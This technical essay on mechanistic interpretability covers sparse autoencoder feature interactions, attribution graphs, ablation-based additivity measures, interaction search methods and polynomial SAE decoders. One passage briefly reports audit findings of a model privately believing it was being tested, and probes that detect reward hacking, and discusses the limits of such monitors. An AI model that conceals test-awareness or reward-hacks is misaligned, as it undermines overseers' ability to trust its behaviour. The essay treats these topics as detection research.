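A list of features can account for common combinations in a small domain if it includes entries for them. With an entry for "A and B together", the effect of the pair no longer has to equal the sum of two separate effects. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Tracing* that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly through what they call lookup-table features, one of which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Covering all pairs of final digits takes only 55 such features if order doesn't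 matter.

Ordinary text has no such limit. Even the small crosscoder would need over a million extra entries for its pairs alone. Training doesn't allocate extra entries so neatly anyway. Larger dictionaries can show feature splitting, where several narrow features replace a broad one, as "algebra" and "geometry" might replace "math". In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". Splitting is often harmless, because the narrow features are still easy to recognise.

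Feature absorption, which can leave a "starts with S" feature inactive on "short", is a worse problem for a list of features. In one of the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, removing the "short" feature on that word affected the model's spelling answer far more than removing any other feature. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of the "short" feature's direction.

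The sparsity penalty encourages feature absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and the word "short" contains both at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, so training favours the merged feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and their results suggest that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity won't solve it.

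A larger dictionary can make interactions harder to study, because a general feature may be inactive on inputs where a more specific one is active. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew.

Even an ideal dictionary of combinations would not answer the main question, which is how the network computes "A and B together" from A and B. That computation requires a nonlinear step.

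### Reading the result from a later layer

If a later layer contains a feature for the result, one could infer the rule by comparing the lists before and after the computation across many examples, as long as they include the necessary combinations of features. But if A and B never occur together in the data, the OR and XOR networks produce the same lists on every example. Even a large collection of text will include few of the possible feature combinations in a controlled form.

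A list of features also depends on its labels, which researchers often choose by reading texts on which a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 "the sum ends in 5", because of what came next in the texts where it was active. But the feature isn't active on 7 + 8, which also ends in 5. They caught the mistake by checking the feature on all two-digit additions. Researchers can't check every relevant input for a feature related to refusing a request, for example.

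In this case, the intermediate feature is a necessary part of the computation. Suppose a single feature receives one contribution from each number and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that it is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, because both make 5. The inputs for these two sums add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since the same four contributions are involved. The feature must therefore also be active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, even though neither makes 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. Because of it, the model can't get from the two numbers to a general "sum is 5" feature in one step. Something like the lookup-table features must come in between, which can't be seen from the answer in the last layer.

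### Working without a full account

Some of the largest interpretability teams now put less effort into explaining whole computations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical safety problems directly. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Another is the need to find out why models have done things their developers didn't want.

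Several methods are useful without modelling interactions between features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, took a classifier that had learned to use gender as a shortcut for profession and removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task, after which the classifier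 generalised better.

These results seem to me to settle the practical question for many uses, but not the question of explanation.

A monitor needs only a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour, however the network produces it. Interactions matter when someone wants to rely on the monitor beyond the cases used to test it. A probe may work on every known example of cheating and still miss a new one because a feature absent from those examples changes the signal. An edit that is safe alone may have a different effect when combined with another. Lindsey reports that the tools for translating activations into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. When an investigator asks why a model did something, a list of the features active at the time suggests possible causes but doesn't establish which were responsible.

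### Sparse feature circuits

The standard way to explain a computation in terms of features is with a circuit, a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges represent the effects of one feature on another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still listed how to connect sparse features into circuits as an unsolved question. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) likewise argues that research on feature directions had not yet revealed the full graph of dependencies, the function being computed or the mechanism.

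Marks and colleagues build a sparse feature circuit from pairs of inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They choose a number to explain, in this case the difference between the log-probabilities of a plural and a singular verb. A feature's effect is the change in this number when the feature takes its value from the other input while everything before it stays the same. Features and edges with large average effects stay in the circuit. The graph also has nodes for the SAEs' reconstruction errors, so it accounts for what the features leave out.

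Running the model once per feature would take too long, so the researchers estimate the effects from slopes. The simplest method multiplies the change in a feature's strength by the slope of the output at the original input. This can be inaccurate. If A contributes 3 to the soft AND neuron, the other feature contributes 2, and the bias is −4, the neuron outputs 1. Its slope there is 1, so the estimated effect of removing A is −3, but the true effect is −1 because the output can't fall below zero. A better method averages the slope at ten points between the original and the replacement value. In this example, the slope is 1 at three of the points and 0 at the other seven, so the estimate is −0.9.

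On subject-verb agreement, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and about 500 did so for Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to account for half. All these tests left out the first third of the circuit because it mostly handles specific words. To get a graph small enough to read for sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", the researchers cut the Pythia circuit to 86 nodes, which accounted for only 21% of performance. The smaller circuit still had an understandable structure, with some features that detect whether the main noun is plural, some that detect the end of the inserted clause, and others that promote the matching verb form.

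Such a circuit scores each node and edge individually. For the soft AND neuron, removing A, B, or both changes the output by −1 in each case. The circuit would correctly include both features, but their scores add up to −2, and a reader can't tell from the scores that removing either feature has the same effect as removing both.

### Attribution graphs and what they leave out

Ameisen and colleagues make the effects between features exactly linear for a given prompt. They replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder and add error terms so that the output matches the original model's. They also freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors of layer normalisation, which means that they treat the values from this prompt as constants. The input to any feature t is then a plain sum, apart from constants:

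input to t = Σ (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The sum runs over all earlier nodes s that can reach t, and each term is one edge of the attribution graph. The remaining nonlinearity is the feature's activation function, JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU that leaves its input unchanged above a threshold and otherwise outputs zero.

Features still interact, but their interactions now depend on this threshold. Suppose A and B contribute 3 and 2 to a feature. If its threshold is 4, the feature has strength 0 for A alone, 0 for B alone and 5 for both, so it works as an AND and the second difference is 5. If its threshold is 1, the strengths are 3, 2 and 5, and the second difference is 0. On a prompt with both A and B, the graphs for the two cases show the same edges, 3 and 2, and the same feature strength, 5. A reader can't tell which case applies without looking up the threshold or trying other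 prompts.

The graphs lead to testable predictions. For 36 + 59, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for "ends in 9" are reversed, but the model answered 91. In more systematic tests, the graphs predicted the effects of such changes reasonably well a few layers later and much worse many layers later.

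Each graph describes only one prompt, because active features and attention weights differ between prompts. It omits inactive features by default, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question mentions a familiar person. To find these features, they had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

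Freezing attention leaves a larger gap. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the head attended there because the word "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind. One possible remedy is to attribute attention scores to pairs of query and key features, though the number of pairs grows quadratically.

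In the January example, the attribution graph would have an edge from "starts with J" to "J". It would have no edges for the influence of "first letter wanted" and "word being asked about" on the attention weight, although without either of them the edge would be only about a sixth as strong.

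## Measuring interactions by removing features in combination

An attribution graph looks the same whether the effects of two features add up or the features work as an AND. One way to tell the two cases apart is to remove each feature alone, then both together, and compare the model's outputs. With more than two features, this means removing many different combinations and checking how well the features' separate effects predict their joint effects. Ma and colleagues developed this into a measurement for SAE features in October 2026.

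### Sixteen features, switched on and off at random

The method handles one prompt at a time, at one layer and one token position:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store the activation.
2. Use an SAE for that layer to find the 16 features with the greatest strength.
3. Flip a coin for each of the 16 features. On tails, subtract the feature's contribution (its strength times its direction). Leave everything else unchanged, including weaker features and the reconstruction error.
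4. Run the remaining layers on the edited activation and record one number, for example how far the logit of the correct verb exceeds that of the incorrect one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 384 random subsets.

Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so the sample covers about 0.6% of them. Ma and colleagues fit two models to 256 of the 384 responses. The single-effect model predicts the response g(S) to a subset S from a constant and one coefficient per feature:

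g(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the features i in S

The additive model has 17 coefficients. The pair model adds a coefficient θᵢⱼ for every pair of features both in S. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, so this model has 137 coefficients. If there are no interactions among three or more features, θᵢⱼ is the second difference of i and j. Both models then predict the responses to the other 128 subsets.

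### The SAE Additivity Residual

The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the share of the variation in the response that even the best model of a given order fails to reproduce. For single effects,

SAR₁ = mean squared error of the best single-effect model / variance of the response

where both averages run over all subsets, each equally likely. SAR₂ is the same ratio for the best pair model.

The soft AND neuron, with contributions of 3 and 2 and a bias of −4, outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 in the other three cases. These four outputs have a variance of 3/16. The best single-effect model starts at −0.25 and adds 0.5 for each feature, so it predicts −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Each prediction is off by 0.25, which gives a mean squared error of 1/16. Dividing this by the variance gives an SAR₁ of 1/3. Adding a coefficient for the pair makes the fit exact, so SAR₂ is 0.

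Ma and colleagues prove that the residual consists entirely of interactions. To see why, let a be +1 if A is present and −1 if it is absent, and define b in the same way. The neuron's output is then exactly

0.25 + 0.25a + 0.25b + 0.25ab

With fair coin flips, a, b and ab are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The variance of the output is therefore the sum of their squared coefficients, 3 × 0.25² = 3/16. The best single-effect model keeps the first three terms and loses the last, which contributes 1/16 to the variance. The second difference is 1 here, and the coefficient of ab is always a quarter of the second difference.

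For 16 features, the same expansion has a term for every subset, and the theorem says

SARᵣ = Σ (1/4)^|B| · (average of Δ(B | T))² / V

The sum runs over all sets B of more than r features, and V is the variance of the response. Δ(B | T) is the second difference for a pair, the third difference for a triple, and so on, averaged over all sets T of the other features. Because the formula squares this average, a pair whose second difference is +1 in half of the backgrounds and −1 in the other half contributes nothing as a pair. Its variance appears in the terms for larger sets.

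For the neuron with contributions of 3 and −2 and no bias, SAR₁ is 1/6. For XOR it is 1. Each feature's effects in the two backgrounds cancel, so the single-effect model predicts no effect from either feature.

Since SAR₁ is a share of the variance, large separate effects can hide an interaction. Suppose a third feature, when present, always adds 10 to a score that includes the soft AND neuron's output. The variance rises from 3/16 to about 25.2, and SAR₁ drops from 33% to 0.25%, although A and B interact exactly as before. A low SAR₁ means that single effects predict the response well overall, but some pairs may still interact in ways that matter.

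The residual also limits how badly the best model of each order can rank subsets. If each misordered pair of subsets is weighted in proportion to the squared difference between their responses, the total ordering error can't exceed SAR and can be much smaller. For the soft AND neuron, SAR₁ is 1/3, but the single-effect model never reverses two subsets with different outputs.

### Features that are already active

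Ma and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours each, for a total of 18 settings. The behaviours include copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun and recalling a fact. On the median prompt, single effects left between 1.5% and 8.2% of the variation unexplained.

The effects of features that are already active mostly add up, but including pairs still improves the predictions. Rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of unseen subsets, rose from an average of 0.9782 to 0.9959 with pairs, and it improved in all 18 settings. The loss from choosing the subset that the model ranks first instead of the best one fell from 2.7% to 0.5% of the range of responses.

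Adding 120 coefficients might improve a model regardless of what they represent. To test this, Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 models per prompt, each using 120 randomly chosen triples in place of the pairs. The pair model ranked unseen subsets better than the median triple model in every setting, which is good evidence that pairs account for much of the missing structure.

The size of the remaining error is much less certain. With 137 coefficients and only 256 responses to fit them to, the pair model has a substantial fitting error of its own, and the reported SAR₂ includes it. A standard approximation for least squares says that p coefficients fitted to n responses multiply the error on new data by about 1 + p/(n − p − 1). Ma and colleagues report the pair model's residual for four sample sizes, so the rule is easy to check:

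| Subsets used for fitting | Reported residual | Predicted inflation | Residual after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.0307 | 7.2 | 0.0042 |
| 192 | 0.0152 | 3.5 | 0.0043 |
| 224 | 0.0110 | 2.6 | 0.0043 |
| 256 | 0.0092 | 2.2 | 0.0042 |

The corrected values agree almost perfectly, so more than half of the reported pair residual is probably fitting error. Fitting error inflates the single-effect model's residual by only about 7%. Pairs therefore explain a larger share of what single effects miss than the published figures indicate. The same correction would raise the lowest published share, 28% for number comparison in Gemma, to roughly 65%.

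The share left unexplained by single effects also depends on the layer. All 18 settings use layers well past the middle of their models. When the researchers removed features at layer 8 or 9 instead, single effects left between 11% and 32% unexplained on the behaviours they tested. For factual recall in Mistral, the unexplained share was 27% at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24, probably partly because fewer nonlinear layers remain after layer 24. But for name copying in Llama, it rose from 20% at layer 8 to 26% at layer 27.

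### Combining steering directions

Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activation to change what the model does. Ma and colleagues took 16 features from a published steering method, CorrSteer, each with its own layer and a fixed strength. They added 1,024 random combinations of these features to Llama-3.1 8B and recorded its accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. They used half of the combinations for fitting and half for testing.

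| | Single effects | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Active features, rank fidelity | 0.9782 | 0.9959 |
| Steering, unexplained share | 0.6424 | 0.3891 |
| Steering, rank fidelity | 0.5874 | 0.7790 |

The combined effect of added steering directions is not the sum of their separate effects. The single-effect model leaves nearly two thirds of the variation unexplained, so someone who measured each direction separately could easily choose a poor combination. The pair model explains much more of the variation, and correcting for fitting error would bring its unexplained share closer to 0.28.

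The results for individual subjects are less consistent. Including pairs raised rank fidelity in 10 of the 14 subjects, with the largest gain in chemistry, from 0.32 to 0.71. In law, rank fidelity fell from 0.51 to 0.42, and the unexplained share rose from 0.77 to 0.93. The best pair model cannot be worse than the best single-effect model, because a pair model with all its pair coefficients set to zero is a single-effect model. The poor result in law must therefore come from estimating the coefficients from limited data.

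The two experiments differ in more than whether the features were already active or were added, so their results don't establish that active features combine additively and added ones don't. The steering directions are added at 16 different layers, so the effect of an early one passes through layers that later ones have changed. The steering experiment also uses a different score, accuracy, which changes only when a different answer gets the highest logit. If the correct answer's logit trails the highest by 1.5 and two directions each raise it by 1, neither direction alone changes the answer but both together do, even though their effects on the logits add exactly. A fairer comparison would measure logits in both experiments and add the steering directions at a single layer.

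### Unusual activations and the choice of features

On average, the coin flips remove 8 of the 16 strongest features at once. No ordinary text produces such an activation, so the later layers may respond to it in ways they never normally do. Ma and colleagues tried two gentler versions in nine settings. When they kept each feature with a probability of 0.75, pairs still improved the ranking in all nine. When they subtracted only half of each removed feature's contribution, SAR₁ fell in eight. This drop is expected, because smaller changes push fewer neurons across the bend in their activation function, and it means that SAR₁ partly reflects the size of the intervention.

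In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examined how far steering takes a model from its normal activations. They grouped similar prompts and found that the typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside the directions in which activations varied within a group. Each group had at most 11 prompts, which can vary in at most 10 directions, so this is weak evidence about the full range of natural text. But it does show that a small sample of prompts isn't enough to determine how the model will respond to such an edit.

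The 16 strongest features on a prompt may leave out some that matter, including weak ones that interact strongly. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem when they ranked features by their statistical association with the output. When Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak", it gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, but removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example as an illustration, but in their wider tests, features selected by slopes also had larger effects on new prompts than features selected by correlation.

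Adding features to the set changes SAR. For number comparison in Gemma-3 1B, SAR₁ rose from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20. SAR therefore describes a particular set of features on a particular prompt, rather than a fixed property of the model.

The restriction to one position excludes some interactions. In the January example, an experiment that edits only the activation at "is" can't remove the key feature at "January", so it can't find the second difference between the query and key features.

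### The rotation test

A vector can be split into parts in many ways, so the interactions might depend on how the SAE splits it. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them. The mixtures span the same space as the originals and have the same total, so only the pieces that the experimenter switches on and off are different.

A case with three features shows what this can do. Suppose their contributions are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Three ReLU neurons without biases each read one coordinate, and the output is the sum of the neurons. Each feature adds 3 to the output whatever else is present, so there is no interaction and SAR₁ is 0. A valid rotation gives the pieces

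(−1, 2, 2), (2, −1, 2) and (2, 2, −1)

These pieces also add up to (3, 3, 3). The first piece alone now gives 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, and so does the second. The two together make (1, 1, 4), which gives 6, so their second difference is 6 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −2. SAR₁ has risen to about 0.03, although the network and the complete activation are the same.

In real models, SAE features had a lower median SAR₁ than the rotated pieces in all 18 settings. In Mistral, the gap was especially wide for subject-verb agreement (0.0218 for SAE features and 0.1196 for rotated pieces) but very small for number comparison (0.0646 and 0.0656).

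The test shows that the amount of interaction depends on the coordinates. An SAE's coordinates usually give a simpler account of joint effects than random ones do, although SAE training doesn't optimize for this. But random mixtures are a weak baseline, and they can also set features to unnatural strengths. In the example, switching on only the first piece puts the first feature at −1/3 of its normal contribution, which removing SAE features never does. Part of the gap may therefore arise because random mixtures produce activations even less natural than those from removing SAE features. The test also doesn't show that SAE features are the best coordinates, or that the network uses them.

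A better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more additive features either. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. Across prompts, a higher SAR₁ was associated with more errors in predicting whether removing a group of features would raise or lower the score, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. The correlations between reconstruction error and these prediction errors were between −0.11 and −0.01.

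### Dictionaries trained from another random seed

If interactions depend on the coordinates, they may also depend on the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting values and therefore many of the features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. These SAEs had about 131,000 features and were trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B.

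Features that recur across SAEs seem to be more important. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. Many features had a close match in almost every other SAE, while a smaller, unstable group had one in almost none. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space across seeds. The SAEs had apparently learned the same region but divided it into different features, much as if the feature directions had been rotated within it.

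This is a problem for any claim about a specific pair of features. Suppose one SAE has features A and B in such a region, and another has two mixtures of them. The model responds the same way to any given activation whichever SAE is used, but the two SAEs give different second differences.

Features from different SAEs can match in direction and still have different effects when removed. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed single SAE features from vision models and, separately, their closest matches in SAEs trained with other seeds. A match passed if its effect differed from the original effect by at most half of the original's size. Between 12% and 70% of matches passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. None passed when Li shuffled the matches. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even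 though they agreed well in direction and in what activated them.

An interaction can carry over only if both of its features do. If the two passed independently, these rates mean that both would pass in between 1.4% and 49% of pairs. Even in those pairs, Li's tolerance is half of a single feature's effect, which can easily be larger than the interaction.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares whole graphs of connections between features from SAEs trained with two different seeds. Matching features one to one reproduced only 0.22 of a graph, measured by its squared weights. Writing each feature as a combination of several features from the other SAE raised this to 0.57. On the part of the graph that an analyst would select as important, such combinations reproduced 0.85, but only 0.47 when the other graph kept only its own selected features. Much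 of the structure is therefore present in both SAEs, but the cut-off for what to include falls in different places.

None of these experiments measures second differences across seeds, but they suggest that a summary such as SAR₁ may be fairly stable, since it doesn't depend on the names of the features. They also suggest that a list of the strongest pairs probably isn't stable, so anyone who reports one should repeat the measurement with a second SAE.

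### Searching among hundreds of candidates

Every pair can have its own coefficient when there are only sixteen features. With 300 active features, the pair model would have more than 45,000 coefficients, and fitting it would take at least as many runs of the network for a single prompt. Search methods for larger sets avoid this by assuming most coefficients are close to zero.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for interactions among up to about 1,000 parts of an input, such as words or sentences. It masks some of the words and records the model's output. For a film review with the phrase "never fails to impress", methods that score words separately treat "never" and "fails" as positive. SPEX finds that the positive effect comes from the two words together.

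The method uses the same expansion into products of +1 and −1 as the theorem about SAR. Each set of words has one coefficient, and SPEX looks for the few large ones without testing every set:

1. It chooses the masks so that the coefficients fall into groups and each measurement shows the sum of one group. If large coefficients are rare, many groups contain only one.
2. It repeats the measurements with the state of certain words flipped, so that masked words become visible and visible ones masked. Flipping one word reverses the sign of a coefficient exactly when that word belongs to its set.
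3. From the pattern of sign changes, it works out which words belong to the set. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to repair garbled messages, determines which words to flip together, so it doesn't have to flip each one separately.

A 100-word input has about 79 million sets of up to five words. SPEX needs roughly 20,000 model runs to find the important ones. On long inputs, its predictions for new masks were up to 20% more accurate than those of methods that don't model interactions.

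There is some direct evidence that large coefficients are rare. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) tested every combination of masked inputs on short prompts and found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to closely reproduce the outputs.

Twenty thousand runs per prompt is still a lot of computation for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by also assuming that if a set of three words matters, the pairs within it usually matter too. In 20 examples from two tasks, more than 80% of the relevant smaller sets were also among the largest coefficients. ProxySPEX masks words at random, trains a series of small decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

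The method is weakest when this assumption fails. XOR is the simplest case, because its pair coefficient is large and both single coefficients are zero. A decision tree splits on one input at a time, and neither input of an XOR improves the prediction by itself, so there is no basis for splitting on either first. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that performance drops when interactions are few but not nested in this way.

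The researchers also applied ProxySPEX inside a model, to attention heads instead of words. They switched off random sets of heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in accuracy in the last three layers than in the first three. When the researchers used these results to choose which heads to remove, the model stayed more accurate than when they chose heads by their individual effects.

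Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, improved on this with ProxySHAP, which also fits decision trees but computes Shapley-type interaction scores from them exactly and much faster. It can then estimate the trees' errors and correct for them. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX. The correction helps when there are fewer than about 30 inputs. With more inputs, and especially for interactions among three or more of them, it often adds more noise than it removes unless the number of model runs is very large.

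The published tests of these methods use words, sentences, image patches, training examples and attention heads, rather than SAE features. The mathematics also applies to SAE features, since a feature can be on or off just as a word can. Butler and colleagues used 2 to 8 times n log₂ n runs for n inputs. For 300 active features, that would be about 5,000 to 20,000 runs per prompt, which is feasible for a small model. It would be wise to check first whether interactions between SAE features are also nested, because the features that matter in a toxic combination of two harmless requests, for example, might have almost no effect separately.

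The output of such a search can also be hard to use. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) assessed SPEX, which Yu had helped develop. They gave it partial credit for accuracy but none for giving different readers a shared understanding, because people find complex combinations of words and phrases difficult to interpret. They also noted that SPEX had been tested on only a handful of datasets. A list of 200 coefficients for SAE features would be even harder to read, since each feature also needs a reliable label.

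## Dictionaries that represent combinations of features

The removal experiments measure how the effects of an SAE's existing features combine. Some researchers have instead changed the dictionary, adding decoder terms for features that are active together. These terms should capture the part of an activation that a plain sum of features misses.

### The "Starbucks" problem

In the "Starbucks" example, suppose "star" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "coffee" has the direction (0, 1, 0), and the third coordinate is positive for brands. A sentence about drinking coffee under the stars might produce the activation (1, 1, 0), and the name "Starbucks" might produce (1, 1, 1). A linear decoder with only the "star" and "coffee" features returns (1, 1, 0) for both, which is why Koromilas and colleagues argue that an ordinary SAE needs a separate feature for "Starbucks".

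An SAE's dictionary may have a separate entry for a combination of features even when the network only adds the parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to reconstruct every coloured shape as the sum of a colour and a shape. But a dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, such as "blue square", incurs a lower sparsity penalty because each input activates one feature instead of two.

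Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on a tiny network whose true features they knew. The SAEs mostly learned pairs of these features, across a range of learning rates and penalties. When three quarters of the examples contained only one feature, the SAEs found the true features more often, but still not reliably.

Some compound features are sums of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it split an "Einstein" feature into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a training penalty on features that decompose in this way.

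"Starbucks" may be a similar case. In the example sentence from Koromilas and colleagues, about beer with a shot of espresso, the ordinary SAE has an active feature whose top tokens are "Apple" and "Google". Adding "company" to "coffee" distinguishes the brand from coffee under the stars without multiplying features. The sum in the original example fails partly because "star" is an odd feature to include.

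A sum can even preserve the roles of its parts. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, compare a duck perched on a capybara with a capybara perched on a duck. If x and y are the vectors for the duck and the capybara, x + y is the same for both scenes. But if the network applies a matrix A to the upper animal's vector and a matrix B to the lower one's, the sums are Ax + By and Ay + Bx, which usually differ. An SAE trained on such activations would probably find two "duck" features, one for each position, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features.

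So a dictionary entry for a compound is weak evidence that a linear decoder is inadequate. A more direct test is to add product terms and see what they contribute.

### How PolySAE works

PolySAE, the dictionary that Koromilas and colleagues propose, keeps the linear encoder of an ordinary SAE and changes only the decoder.

The obvious design would give every pair of features its own vector. For the 16,384 features that they use, that means 134 million pairs. In GPT-2 Small, where each vector has 768 numbers, the decoder would need about 103 billion parameters for pairs alone. PolySAE makes the pairs share a much smaller set of vectors:

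p = P u

ĥ = bias + C₁p + λ₂C₂(q ∗ q) + λ₃C₃(q ∗ q ∗ q)

Here u is the list of feature strengths. The matrix P compresses it into 768 weighted sums, and q contains the first 64 of them. The symbol ∗ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so q ∗ q is the list of squared entries of q. The matrices C₁, C₂ and C₃ turn the results into vectors in activation space. Training sets the numbers λ₂ and λ₃, and if both are zero, the decoder is an ordinary linear one.

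For GPT-2 Small, this adds about 690,000 parameters to an SAE with 25 million, or a little under 3%. Training took about 20% longer.

This saving limits the quadratic vectors the dictionary can give to pairs of features, because each one must be a linear combination of the same 64 columns of C₂. Koromilas and colleagues found that using more than 64 columns didn't improve reconstruction in GPT-2 Small.

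### Expanding the square

To see what the quadratic term does, take just one entry of q and two features. If P gives the features the weights a and b, the entry is au₁ + bu₂, and its square is

(au₁ + bu₂)² = a²u₁² + 2ab·u₁u₂ + b²u₂²

Only the middle term requires both features to be active. Each of the other two requires only one, so the quadratic term also changes what each feature contributes by itself.

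Suppose a and b are both 1, and the decoder multiplies the square by 0.5 and adds the result along the "brand" coordinate. It adds 0.5 when either "star" or "coffee" is active alone at strength 1, and 0.5 · 2² = 2 when both are active at strength 1. The second difference is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 1, so half of the "brand" contribution comes from the interaction and half from the separate features.

The linear term could correct this at a single strength by giving "star" a "brand" component of −0.5. But when "star" has strength 2, the linear term contributes −1 and the square contributes +2, so a text about a very prominent star still gets 1 unit of "brand".

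Two entries of q can produce a pure product, because

(u₁ + u₂)² − (u₁ − u₂)² = 4u₁u₂

With only 64 entries for 16,384 features, though, the decoder can't generally cancel the squares for every feature at once.

Koromilas and colleagues measure the interaction strength of a pair by the length of its vector in the quadratic term:

B₁₂ = length of λ₂C₂(P₁ ∗ P₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the columns of P for the two features, cut to their first 64 entries. This formula isolates the cross term from the squares. In the example, B₁₂ is 0.5, and the quadratic part of the second difference has length 2 · B₁₂ · u₁ · u₂ = 1, as before. B₁₂ leaves out the cubic term, which also contributes to the interaction of two features because the cube of au₁ + bu₂ contains u₁²u₂ and u₁u₂².

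One can compute B₁₂ from the dictionary's trained weights without running any text through the language model. The language model's own weights don't appear in the formula.

### Evidence from four language models

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models. They used three types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they choose the active features, and tested how well a single feature could classify texts by language, profession, sentiment and similar properties. The F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that are correct with the share of relevant texts that the classifier flags. Averaged over the three types, the scores are:

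| Model | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

PolySAE is ahead in all twelve comparisons, by about 8 points on average. The gain is smallest for the largest model, so it may not carry over to much larger models, though four models that differ in many other ways are not enough to establish a trend.

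PolySAE's average advantage falls from 8.3 to 5.5 points when the classifier can use five features instead of one. The five-feature figure comes from adding the published improvements from one to five features to the single-feature scores. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary version scores 7 points higher with five features. PolySAE seems to concentrate information in fewer features, which is useful, but some of the information behind its single-feature gains was already available in other features of the ordinary dictionary.

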